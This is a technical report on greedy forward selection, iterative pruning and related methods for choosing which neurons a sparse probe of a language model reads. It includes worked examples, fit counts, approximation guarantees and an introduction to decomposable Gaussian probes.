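# Greedy forward selection and iterative pruning of the neurons a probe reads

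## Choosing which neurons a probe may read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity, while keeping the network fixed. If a probe can predict from the activity of a language model's neurons whether a verb is in the past tense, that activity carries information about tense in a form that a simple classifier can use. An ordinary probe reads every neuron in a layer, but a sparse probe reads only a few, so researchers have to choose which ones.

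Forward selection adds neurons one at a time, keeping at each step the one that helps the probe most. Iterative pruning starts with a whole layer, discards the neurons that seem least useful to the probe, retrains the probe and repeats. Both methods take more computation than ranking neurons by a simple statistic, and the two can choose different neurons for the same property. Statisticians call this problem "feature selection" because they use "feature" to mean an input to the classifier. Here, "feature" always means the property that the probe predicts.

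### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, h, with d coordinates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations from a middle layer of Google's model and uses them to classify requests. The model processes each request once, and the probe classifies it at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking a second language model.

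In this report, a neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector that a probe may read. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for values that have just passed through a nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each coordinate separately. Because the function acts on coordinates separately, there is some reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something by itself. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) uses the word for any dimension of a word representation.

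The usual probe is a logistic regression. It gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out the quantity to minimise for N labelled sentences:

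−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights, and the experimenter tunes its strength α on separate data. A k-sparse probe is the same classifier with at most k nonzero weights. A probe fit is one training run of a probe on one set of neurons, and the number of fits mostly determines how much computation a search takes.

### Why limit a probe to k neurons

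A probe that reads a whole layer can show that the layer holds a piece of information, but reveals little about which neurons hold it. Limiting the probe to a few neurons helps locate the information, and gradually raising their number, k, shows how concentrated it is. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) does both for one feature, whether a machine wrote the text. The study drew on 9,216 neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For each of six text generators, between 45 and 62 neurons appeared in at least 12 of 15 repeated selections. A probe restricted to those neurons reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for the larger probe.

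A short list also gives an experimenter specific neurons to intervene on. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) trains a sparse classifier to recognise repetitive or sycophantic output, keeps the neurons with positive weights, and alters their activations to steer the model. Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe with few weights is less able to memorise accidental patterns in its training data.

But a probe can score well on its dataset even when the neurons it reads are not devoted to the feature. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, comparing neurons with the units of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a layer with only a few units active at once. The neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly contained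 the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder units.

How much careful choice matters also depends on k. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) trains probes to detect false factual statements and compares its selected neurons with 250 random draws from the same layers, at sizes from 4 to 256. The selected neurons beat the random average up to 64 neurons in the Mistral model, and they stayed slightly ahead up to 128 in Llama. Random sets of a few hundred neurons recovered much of the signal, so a computationally heavy search may add little when k is in the hundreds.

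### The search problem and its size

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues state the task as an optimisation. Let C be a set of neurons. For each C, train a separate probe that reads only those neurons, and score it on held-out examples, meaning examples that played no part in its training. The goal is the set that achieves

max Σₙ log p(yₙ | hₙ restricted to C), over all sets C with at most k neurons

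The sum is the log-likelihood of the held-out labels. It rises as the probe assigns more probability to the right answers, and falls sharply when the probe makes confident mistakes. Accuracy, or any other score for a set of neurons, would also work.

Trying every set of neurons is infeasible at realistic sizes. The standard BERT model's activation vectors have 768 coordinates, and there are about 2.2 trillion ways to choose five of them. At a thousand probe fits per second, the search would take about 70 years. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Forward selection reaches five neurons with 3,830 fits, which would take under four seconds at the same rate.

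### Forward selection

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each neuron outside the set, train a probe on the set plus that neuron and score the probe on held-out data.
3. Add the neuron whose probe scored best.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the set has k neurons.

Some versions also stop as soon as no addition improves the score. The first round takes d fits and the second d − 1, so selecting k of d neurons takes kd − k(k−1)/2 fits. For fifty neurons out of 768, that is 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues rounded up to kd, estimated about 38,400 fits, and judged this impractical for neural-network probes, which need many passes over the data. That many fits is practical for a small logistic regression.

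### Iterative pruning

1. Start with all d neurons, or with a large shortlist, and train a probe on them.
2. Rate how much the probe depends on each neuron.
3. Drop the neuron with the lowest rating, or several of the lowest.
4. Retrain the probe on the remaining neurons, and return to step 2 until k are left.

The amount of computation depends almost entirely on how one carries out step 2. Pruning by performance directly measures the loss from removing each neuron by taking it out, retraining the probe, recording the score, and putting the neuron back before trying the next. Going from m neurons to m − 1 takes m fits, and pruning a layer of d neurons one at a time down to a handful takes about d²/2. This version doesn't need the initial fit in step 1. Pruning by weight size drops the neuron whose weight in the current probe is closest to zero, which takes one fit per step, however many neurons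 remain.

This saving has a drawback, because a weight is only an indirect sign of usefulness. If one neuron's activations are ten times larger than another's, it needs a weight ten times smaller for the same effect, so the experimenter should first put all neurons on a common scale. Overlap between neurons is harder to deal with. When two neurons carry identical signals, a probe with the squared penalty above splits the weight evenly between them, and each looks half as important as it would alone. Retraining after one is removed corrects this, because the remaining neuron takes on the other's weight, but a step that removes many neurons at once may remove both. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expect selection by performance to be more robust for reasons like these.

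Dropping the input with the smallest weight sometimes does less harm than one might expect. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that, for a linear support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression, this rule drops the input whose removal is estimated to change the training objective least. Removing that input can still hurt held-out performance more than removing another would.

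The counts below are for a probe that ends with five neurons, chosen first from 768 and then from 16,384. The larger number is the width of one nonlinear layer in the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Both kinds of pruning remove one neuron at a time.

| Method | Probe fits from 768 | Probe fits from 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of five | about 2.2 trillion | about 9.8 quintillion |
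| Forward selection | 3,830 | 81,910 |
| Pruning by performance | 295,281 | about 134 million |
| Pruning by weight size | 764 | 16,380 |
| Ranking by a statistic | 1 | 1 |

A probe on three neurons trains much faster than a probe on seven hundred, which widens the gap in training time between forward selection and pruning by performance. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, mostly searched forward for this reason, though they granted that a backward search may in theory catch inputs that work only in combination. Backward elimination can need fewer fits when the final set is large. *Feature selection*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of keeping seven inputs out of ten, which takes forward selection seven rounds (49 fits) and backward elimination three (27 fits).

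### Wrappers and filters

Kohavi and John distinguish two approaches. A wrapper method trains the classifier on candidate sets and compares the results, treating the classifier as a black box. Forward selection and pruning by performance are wrappers. A filter method scores each input from the data alone, before any classifier enters. (Pruning by weight size sits in between, since it trains probes but reads their weights instead of comparing their scores; Guyon and Elisseeff use the term "embedded" for methods that select during training.)

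The simplest way to filter neurons is to rank them by mean difference, which is the absolute difference between a neuron's average activation on examples with the feature and its average on examples without it. The probe reads the k neurons with the largest differences and only needs to be fit once. Another common filter ranks neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label.

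Filters take less computation than wrappers, and Guyon and Elisseeff note that ranking inputs one by one also tends to resist overfitting, because it has fewer opportunities to fit chance patterns. But this ranking ignores how neurons work in combination. Two near-copies of the same strong neuron will both rank high, though the second adds almost nothing. The ranking can also give a low place to a neuron that is useful alongside another. Guyon and Elisseeff construct an input whose distribution is the same in both classes, so it is useless alone, but whose noise is correlated with that of a useful input. A classifier can use the first input to cancel noise in the second, so the pair separates the classes better than the useful input does alone. A wrapper can detect both cases, but it requires more fits.

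### Three sets of data

A wrapper search needs its labelled examples split into three sets. The probe learns its weights on the training set. The search chooses neurons by comparing probes on the validation set. The test set is not used until the choice is final, and only the test score counts as the result.

The third part is necessary because the best-scoring of many probes owes its score partly to luck. If 768 probes guess independently at random on 200 validation examples, their average accuracy will be about 50%, but the best of them will typically score around 61%. Forward selection picks the best scorer from many probes in every round. Kohavi and John warn that scores from inside the search, which earlier researchers had reported, are biased upward.

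The bias can be large. The Stanford course notes *K-fold cross-validation* simulate 200 patients with 1,000 random measurements each and assign each diagnosis by coin flip, so no classifier can do better than about 50% error. The simulation picks the 20 measurements that best match the diagnosis, using all the patients, and then estimates the error by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and trains on the rest. The estimate is 3%. Choosing the measurements again in each round, without the held-out patients, brings it back to about 50%. Backward elimination produced the same bias on real data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes analyses with estimated error rates near zero, where samples kept out of the selection gave rates 15 to 20% higher.

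Careful recent work keeps test examples out of neuron selection, even when it selects neurons with a filter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks 1, 20 or 100 units by mutual information, repeats the selection within each training fold when tuning the probe, and measures accuracy on separate test examples.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when a feature is rare. Take 1,000 tokens of which 100 are past-tense verbs. A probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate and useless. Precision and recall look only at how the probe handles the feature itself:

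precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a probe flags 120 tokens in a text with 100 past-tense verbs, and 80 of the flagged tokens are past-tense verbs. Its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, its recall is 80/100, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a probe that always outputs "no" has an F1 of zero.

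Gurnee and colleagues also use precision and recall to diagnose what the selected neurons respond to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the feature, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns when the probe was meant to detect French text.

### Nested sets

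Forward selection never removes a neuron it has added, and pruning never restores one it has removed. Each method therefore produces nested sets, so the four neurons it chooses are always among the five it chooses. Ranking also produces nested sets, since the top four neurons are always among the top five. One run up to k = 50 thus gives a set for every smaller size too, and plotting score against k shows how concentrated the feature is.

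The best sets of neurons need not be nested. The best pair may leave out the best single neuron, in which case no nested sequence can contain both. Kohavi and John observe that there may also be several best sets of the same size, because if two inputs are perfectly correlated, either can replace the other without loss. Forward selection chooses its smallest set first, while pruning starts with its largest, and according to scikit-learn the two directions do not in general give equivalent results.

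## A three-neuron example in which the order of search decides the result

Even with only three neurons, A, B and C, the best pair can leave out the best single neuron. A and B are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is their sum, y = A + B. C is a noisy copy of the label, C = A + B + e, where the noise e is independent of A and B and also has variance 1. Because the label is a quantity rather than a yes or no, the probe can be a least-squares regression, which is easy to score by hand. We assume unlimited data, so that training and held-out scores agree.

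The score is R², the share of the label's variance that the probe explains. For a single neuron X it is

R² = Cov(X, y)² / (Var(X) · Var(y))

The label has variance 2. A has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the label, so A alone explains 1/(1 × 2) = 1/2 of the label's variance, and so does B. C has variance 3 and covariance 2 with the label, so it explains 4/(3 × 2) = 2/3, which makes it the best single neuron.

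Among the pairs, A and B reproduce the label exactly, for an R² of 1. The best probe on A and C gives each a weight of 1/2. Its prediction is A + B/2 + e/2, which differs from the label by B/2 − e/2. That error has variance 1/2, a quarter of the label's variance, so R² is 0.75. By symmetry, B and C also score 0.75.

Forward selection trains three probes in its first round and selects C. In its second round it can only add A or B to C, and either pair scores 0.75. It never tries A and B without C, because it never removes C once selected. It reaches 1 only with all three neurons.

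Pruning starts with all three neurons and an R² of 1. Dropping C leaves R² unchanged, while dropping A or B lowers it to 0.75, so pruning removes C and keeps A and B. Pruning by weight size makes the same choice, since the full probe gives A and B a weight of 1 each and C a weight of 0. But if the experimenter wants a single neuron, pruning has to drop A or B next, which leaves a neuron with an R² of 0.5, while C alone would have given 2/3.

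Each method therefore finds the best set at only one of the two sizes. No nested ranking can do better, because the best single neuron is C and the best pair is {A, B}, which does not include C. Ranking the neurons by their correlation with the label puts C first and A or B second, giving the same pair as forward selection. The extra fits that forward selection requires therefore do not improve the result in this example.

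### A tie that sampling error breaks

If the noise in C has variance 2 instead of 1, C has variance 4, and alone it explains 4/(4 × 2) = 1/2 of the label's variance, exactly as much as A or B. A and B together still score 1, and C with either of them scores 2/3.

The three neurons tie in the first round, so the search starts from whichever one happens to correlate best with the label in the sample. If it starts from A, it adds B next and ends at 1. If it starts from C, it ends at 2/3. The two runs use the same algorithm, network and feature, and differ only through chance variation in the data. The search is path-dependent because its final set depends on an early choice that it makes on almost no evidence and never revisits.

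If all the signals are normally distributed, C has the highest score in the first round in about 30% of large samples, and A and B each do in about 35%. Collecting more data doesn't change these odds, because the three true scores are equal and their sampling errors shrink together.

This also matters when the noise variance v is not exactly 2. C alone scores 2/(2 + v), so with enough data forward selection takes C first whenever v is below 2. Its final two-neuron score is then (2 + v)/(2 + 2v), which is nearly 1 when C is almost a perfect copy of the label and falls towards 2/3 as v approaches 2. Just above 2, forward selection takes A or B first and the final score jumps to 1. The possible loss is therefore largest when v is near 2, where C scores almost the same as A or B and a modest validation set is least able to show which scores higher.

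Pruning avoids the problem here because it drops C first at any noise level. Sampling error affects the result only if pruning continues to a single neuron. It then determines whether A or B remains, since the two score the same.

### Taking back an early choice

The simplest repair lets the search remove neurons as well as add them. An early version added a fixed number of neurons, removed a fixed number, and repeated. Pudil, Novovičová and colleagues (1998), in *Conceptual Base of Feature Selection Consulting System*, object that no theory says which two numbers to use. Pudil, Novovičová and Kittler had introduced an alternative in 1994, floating search, in which the scores themselves decide how far to go back. Somol, Pudil and colleagues (1999), in *Adaptive floating search methods in feature selection*, give the steps:

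1. Add the neuron that improves the score most.
2. Provisionally remove the neuron whose loss hurts least.
3. If the smaller set beats every set of its size found so far, keep the removal and return to step 2. Otherwise put the neuron back and return to step 1.

On the first version of the example, with noise variance 1, this search first adds C, which scores 2/3, and then A, which raises the score to 0.75. Removing A would return it to {C}, which is no better than the best single neuron so far, so it keeps A. It then adds B, and the score reaches 1. Without C, {A, B} also scores 1, above the 0.75 of {A, C}, so the search removes C. Removing a second neuron would lower the score to 0.5, below C's 2/3, so it stops removing neurons. It has now recorded {C} as the best set of one and {A, B} as the best set of two. Both are correct, and the search can record both only because the larger set doesn't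 have to contain the smaller one.

The search had to go on to three neurons before it found the right pair. If it had stopped when it first reached two, it would have returned C and A. Somol and colleagues therefore advise against stopping the first time the set reaches its target size, and let the search run some way past it.

On three neurons, floating search saves nothing because it ends up scoring all seven possible sets. It does save fits in a wide layer, where adding a neuron takes hundreds of fits but checking for a removal takes only a few. To choose five neurons out of 768, going one neuron past the target, floating search needs 4,593 fits for additions and at most 20 for removal checks, provided no removal succeeds. That is about a fifth more than the 3,830 fits of plain forward selection. Each successful removal requires about 760 more fits to refill the set, so the total depends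 on the data.

Floating search doesn't guarantee the best set, as Pudil says in the discussion printed with the 1999 paper. He adds that in most of the comparisons he and his colleagues ran, it found the same set as branch and bound, an exact method that skips groups of sets once it can prove that none of them is the best. That proof requires a score that never falls when the set grows. Validation accuracy can fall when a probe gains a neuron, and Pudil and colleagues recommend floating search for scores like this, as well as for its speed.

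Somol and colleagues also tried steps that add or remove several neurons at once, using the larger groups mainly near the target size. On two datasets, with 65 and 60 measurements, these steps found slightly better sets than ordinary floating search but took longer. In the three-neuron example, a step that adds two neurons would find A and B immediately. But in a layer of 768 neurons, one such step requires scoring 294,528 pairs.

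Zhang's *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models* illustrates the same problem with a drawing, but proposes a different rule. The target in the drawing combines two inputs but lies closer to a third than to either, so forward selection takes the third input first and cannot remove it. Zhang's algorithm records how much each addition reduces the error, then removes the least useful input if doing so raises the error by no more than half of that amount. In the three-neuron example, adding B to C and A raises R² by 0.25, and removing C afterwards leaves R² unchanged, so the algorithm removes C. The rule also prevents the search from adding and removing the same neuron forever, because removals can undo at most half of the progress.

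Zhang's forward step also takes less computation than that of ordinary forward selection. It tries each new neuron by adjusting only that neuron's weight and refits the whole probe once after choosing, so least squares needs only one full fit per addition. *Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for General Convex Smooth Functions over A Cardinality Constraint* (Liu, Fujimaki and Ye, 2014) covers smooth convex losses in general, including the logistic loss. For these losses, trying every candidate means solving many small optimisation problems, and the paper's method avoids most of that work by using the slope of the loss to choose the neuron.

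Zhang simulated 100 examples with 500 inputs, of which five determined the target, and made some of the others moderately correlated with those five. Over 50 repetitions, forward selection picked an average of 1.8 wrong inputs out of five, while the forward-backward algorithm, which can also remove inputs, picked 0.76. The Lasso, which fits all inputs at once under a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, picked 3.2. According to Zhang, forward selection already works well when inputs are uncorrelated, so the gain from removals depends on inputs overlapping, as C does with A and B.

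On real data, house prices in 506 districts of Boston, the more thorough search had a lower training error than forward selection at every set size. Its test error was also lower with two or three inputs, but rose faster than forward selection's as the sets grew. Zhang attributes this to overfitting.

Zhang also explains why pruning can fail when a layer has more neurons than there are training examples. An unpenalised probe on the whole layer can then fit every label perfectly, even after any one neuron is removed, so the training error doesn't show which neuron to drop. Pruning did well in the example because, with unlimited data, it could measure exactly how useful C was.

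### Swaps and parallel paths

Another fix is to swap neurons while keeping the size of the set the same. This method starts from {C, A}, the pair that forward selection returned, and tries exchanging each chosen neuron for each one outside the set. Exchanging C for B gives {A, B}, which scores 1, so one swap is enough. *Feature Selection Algorithms*, a page from UTIA, the Prague institute where Pudil and Somol worked, describes a closely related method called oscillating search, which keeps modifying a set of fixed size as long as the set improves.

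Trying every swap for a set of k neurons out of d takes k(d − k) fits. For five out of 768 that is 3,815, almost as many as the forward search that produced the set, and each improvement requires another pass. The search stops when no single swap improves the set, though swapping two neurons at once might still improve it.

Beam search can prevent this problem by keeping several sets at each size instead of one. In the example, a beam of two might keep C and A in the first round. The second round extends both, so it tries A with B and finds the perfect pair. The number of fits grows roughly in proportion to the width of the beam. With a beam of ten, choosing five neurons from 768 takes up to 31,388 fits.

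A beam search keeps only the highest-ranking sets, so it can still miss the pair A and B. Suppose the layer also contains C′, a second noisy copy of the label with its own independent noise of variance 1. C and C′ are now the two best single neurons and fill a beam of two, so the search never tries A with B. Together, C and C′ score 0.8, because averaging them halves the noise. A beam of three would find A and B, but with fifty noisy copies the beam would need 51 places.

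### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Most of forward selection's cost goes on training probes for neurons that it then rejects. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by looking at the residual, the part of the label that the current probe fails to predict:

1. Start with an empty set, so that the residual is the label itself.
2. Add the neuron most strongly correlated with the residual.
3. Refit the probe on all the chosen neurons and compute the new residual.
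4. Return to step 2 until the set has k neurons.

Each step needs one probe fit, plus one correlation for every remaining neuron, which takes very little computation. Selecting five neurons takes five fits, however wide the layer is.

In the first version, C has the strongest correlation with the label, so the method picks it first. The best probe on C alone predicts (2/3)C, and the residual, y − (2/3)C, has a correlation of 0.41 with each of A and B. The method adds one of them and stops at 0.75. It fails in the same way as forward selection, but uses two fits instead of five.

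Matching pursuit and forward selection can also disagree when neurons overlap. Take the second version, with noise variance 2, and suppose A is already in the set. The residual is B, and C's squared correlation with it is 0.25. Forward selection would measure a larger gain from C, because the probe can subtract the part of C that repeats A, and the remainder, B + e, explains 1/3 of the residual's variance. Matching pursuit therefore underestimates the gain from neurons that overlap heavily with those already chosen. This makes no difference here, since B explains the whole residual and both methods choose it.

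For a logistic probe, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. The method multiplies each neuron's activations by these residuals, sums the products over all examples, and picks the neuron whose sum is furthest from zero. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) defines this general version, which uses the slope of the log-likelihood in place of the least-squares residual. The neurons need to be on a common scale first, as with pruning by weight size.

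Like forward selection, the method gives a set for every size in one run. For this reason, Torabi, Militzer and colleagues (2025) use it in *Scalable Data-Driven Basis Selection for Linear Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* to choose the terms of a model of the forces between atoms. They found no clear pattern in the terms it selected.

The table compares the methods on the first version of the example. The last column gives the number of fits each method would need to choose five neurons out of 768.

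| Method | Pair chosen | R² | Fits for five of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by correlation | C and A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | C and A | 0.75 | 5 |
| Pruning by weight size | A and B | 1 | 764 |
| Forward selection | C and A | 0.75 | 3,830 |
| Floating search, one neuron past the target | A and B | 1 | 4,613 or more |
| Forward selection, then one pass of swaps | A and B | 1 | 7,645 |
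| Beam search (ten sets in the last column) | A and B | 1 | up to 31,388 |
| Pruning by performance | A and B | 1 | 295,281 |

In this example, the amount of computation is only loosely related to the quality of the result. Pruning by weight size finds the better pair with a fifth as many fits as forward selection, though its early fits include more neurons and duplicate neurons can cause it to remove the wrong ones.

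### Why no quick search is always right

Every repair above fails in some cases. This is to be expected, because Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the smallest set of inputs that fits a target to within a given error is NP-hard. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) adapts his construction to a version of the problem that penalizes every nonzero weight.

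The construction turns a known hard puzzle into a choice of neurons. It has 300 examples, all with the label 1, and a large number of neurons, each with activation 1 on exactly three examples and 0 on the rest. To fit all the labels exactly with 100 neurons, a least-squares probe without a constant term needs at least one active neuron on every example. Since each neuron is active on only three examples, the 100 neurons must cover all 300 without overlapping. Computer scientists know of no fast method for deciding whether such a cover exists, and a fast method for choosing neurons would provide one.

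Small or well-structured instances can still be easy to solve. In *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, Jokar and Pfetsch solve small instances exactly and use the solutions to judge faster methods.

Scores on small sets of measurements don't reliably identify the best larger set. In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) rank all possible sets of measurements by how often the best classifier using each set makes errors in telling two classes apart. Adding a measurement can't make the best classifier worse, and they prove that this is the only constraint on the ranking. Every ranking that satisfies it occurs for some pair of classes, even if the measurements are normally distributed in both classes.

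With three neurons, the best pair can therefore be the two neurons that are worst individually, as in the first version of the example. With larger sets, the best five neurons may include none of the best four. Cover and Van Campenhout conclude that no known step-by-step procedure is optimal unless it tries every set. The error rates can vary as freely as the ranking, so a search that skips some sets can do arbitrarily badly.

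### How far forward selection can fall short

Forward selection often works well despite such cases, and Das and Kempe (2011) set out to explain why in *Submodular meets Spectral*. They start from submodularity, or diminishing returns, which means that adding a neuron to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. Nemhauser and colleagues had proved that if a score is submodular and never falls as neurons are added, forward selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of neurons.

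R² doesn't always have diminishing returns. In the first version of the example, adding A to {C} raises the score by 1/12, from 2/3 to 3/4, but adding A to {B, C} raises it by 1/4, three times as much. Forward selection can't account for this because it evaluates one neuron at a time.

Das and Kempe measure the size of this effect with the submodularity ratio, γ. Let f be the score, L a set of neurons already chosen, and S a set of others to add. The ratio compares what the members of S contribute one at a time with what they contribute together:

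γ = min [ Σ over x in S of ( f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L) ) ] / [ f(L ∪ S) − f(L) ]

The minimum is taken over every subset L of the set that forward selection returns and every set S of at most k neurons. If γ is at least 1 for all such sets, returns diminish. If γ is close to 0, some neurons look useless individually but are valuable together.

In this example, the minimum occurs at L = {C} and S = {A, B}. When added to C separately, A and B each contribute 1/12, for a total of 1/6, but when added together they contribute 1/3. So γ = (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5.

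The guarantee follows from γ in two steps. At any stage, adding the whole of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best one. The members of that set, taken one at a time, contribute at least γ times the gap in total, so the best of them closes at least γ/k of it, and forward selection picks a neuron at least that good. After k rounds, at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is never more than e^(−γ). Forward selection therefore reaches at least

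(1 − e^(−γ)) × the best score with k neurons

With γ = 0.5, this bound is 39% of the best score, while forward selection achieves 75%. After choosing C, the gap is 1/3 and γ/k is 1/4, so the second round must raise the score by at least 1/12, and it raises it by exactly that much. Forward selection beats the bound because the first round closes two thirds of the gap, when the argument requires only a quarter.

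Changing the noise in C shows how little the guarantee can reveal about the actual result. The ratio works out at v/(1 + v).

| Noise variance in C | R² reached with two neurons | γ | Guaranteed share of the best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 39% |
| just below 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 49% |

The guarantee improves down the table while the result gets worse. When C is almost a perfect copy of the label, A and B each add little to it, but the pair adds much more by comparison, so γ is tiny. Missing the pair hardly matters, though, because C leaves so little to explain.

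In a real layer γ is also hard to compute, since it is a minimum over an enormous number of sets. Das and Kempe show that γ is never smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the neurons' correlation matrix, which is close to zero when some weighted sum of the neurons nearly cancels out. In the example that eigenvalue is 0.18, which guarantees only 17%. On the datasets they tested, the smallest eigenvalue was close to zero but γ was considerably larger, which they say partly explains why forward selection does well. On sparse autoencoders, researchers have measured how close forward selection comes to the best set in practice.

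Matching pursuit and ranking by correlation need less computation and also have guarantees. For matching pursuit, Das and Kempe's bound multiplies γ by the smallest eigenvalue, which gives 9% in the example, and Elenberg and colleagues improve this to 17%. For ranking by correlation, Das and Kempe divide the value of γ before any neuron is chosen, here 1, by the largest eigenvalue among sets of k neurons. That comes to 63%, higher than the 39% for forward selection, though both methods return the same pair. The guarantee for ranking can easily be the lower of the two. If the layer contains five near-copies of one strong neuron, the largest eigenvalue for sets of five is close to 5, and the guarantee for ranking drops to 20% or less.

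### From least squares to logistic probes

These results concern R², but most probes are logistic regressions. Elenberg and colleagues extend the results to a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. The score is now the improvement in log-likelihood over a model with all weights at zero, and forward selection again achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best improvement possible with k neurons.

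They bound γ using the curvature of the log-likelihood instead of the eigenvalue. The curvature is how sharply the log-likelihood bends as the weights change. Let m be the smallest curvature and M the largest, over all the weight vectors with few nonzero entries that the analysis has to cover. Then γ is at least m/M. For least squares, the curvature is the same everywhere and depends only on how the neurons overlap. For a logistic probe, it also depends on the predictions, because each example contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the probe is 99% confident. If the analysis has to cover weights that make the probe 99% confident on every example, m/M is at most about 1/25, and the guarantee falls below 4%. The bound is thus weakest for the features that a probe predicts most confidently. Adding the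 squared penalty on the weights to the score keeps the curvature above zero, which limits how much the guarantee weakens.

Elenberg and colleagues also show that when forward selection runs for r rounds, where r may exceed k, it reaches at least 1 − e^(−γr/k) of the best score with k neurons. In the first version of the example, a third round raises the guarantee from 39% to 53% and the actual R² from 0.75 to 1. An experimenter who can accept a slightly larger set may therefore match the score of the best small one without backtracking, although the larger set will still include C.

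### A guarantee about scores, not neurons

All these bounds compare scores on the data that the search used. They don't cover the score on held-out examples, where a larger search can do worse, as Zhang's house-price experiment showed. They also don't determine which neurons the search will choose. Das and Kempe distinguish their problem from sparse recovery, in which the label is a combination of a few inputs and the aim is to identify them. Zhang's algorithm has a guarantee for sparse recovery. With high probability it finds exactly the right inputs, provided that a small right set exists, each of its members has a weight clearly above the noise, and no small group of inputs is close to redundant. Someone who probes a language model usually has no independent reason to believe that its neurons meet any of these conditions.

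Elenberg and colleagues caution that a guarantee on the score doesn't clearly translate into one on the weights. They bound the distance between the chosen probe's weights and those of a given sparse probe, but the bound includes the shortfall in score divided by m, the smallest curvature. When neurons overlap heavily, m is small, so a tiny shortfall allows a large difference in weights. This happens in the example with noise variance 0.1, where forward selection reaches 95% of the best score with a weight of 0.91 on C and 0.09 on A, while the perfect probe has a weight of 1 on A, 1 on B and none on C.

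## Forward selection on BERT and fastText word representations

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to select 50 neurons for each of many grammatical features, such as tense, number and case, in 36 languages. At 37,175 probe fits for each combination of language and feature, the more than a hundred combinations would have taken over 3.7 million fits for BERT alone. They instead designed a probe that they could fit once per combination and then use to score any set of neurons.

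### A probe that works for any set of neurons

Logistic regression doesn't allow this, because the best weight for a neuron depends on which other neurons the probe reads. In the three-neuron example with noise variance 1, C has a best weight of 2/3 alone, but 0 alongside A and B. But a neuron's average activation is the same whatever else the probe reads, and so is its covariance with any other neuron, which measures how the two vary together. The Gaussian probe needs only these averages and covariances, along with the frequency of each label:

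1. For each label v, such as past tense, compute the mean vector μᵥ and the covariance matrix Σᵥ of the training examples with that label, and the label's frequency p(v).
2. To read only the neurons in a set C, keep the entries of μᵥ that belong to C, and the rows and columns of Σᵥ that belong to C.
3. For a new word, compute how likely its activations are under each label's Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and convert the results into probabilities with Bayes' rule:

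p(v | h restricted to C) = p(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σ over all labels u of p(u) · N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

Here N is the Gaussian density, computed only on the neurons in C. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such a probe decomposable. Statisticians call the classifier quadratic discriminant analysis.

Take three neurons and two equally common labels, present and past. Present-tense verbs average 0 on every neuron, while past-tense verbs average 1 on neuron 1, 1.2 on neuron 2 and 0 on neuron 3. Both labels have the same covariance matrix:

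| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Crossing out the second row and column gives the probe for neurons 1 and 3. This probe has a two-by-two matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and its means are (0, 0) for present and (1, 0) for past. Fitting Gaussians to those two neurons from scratch would give the same numbers.

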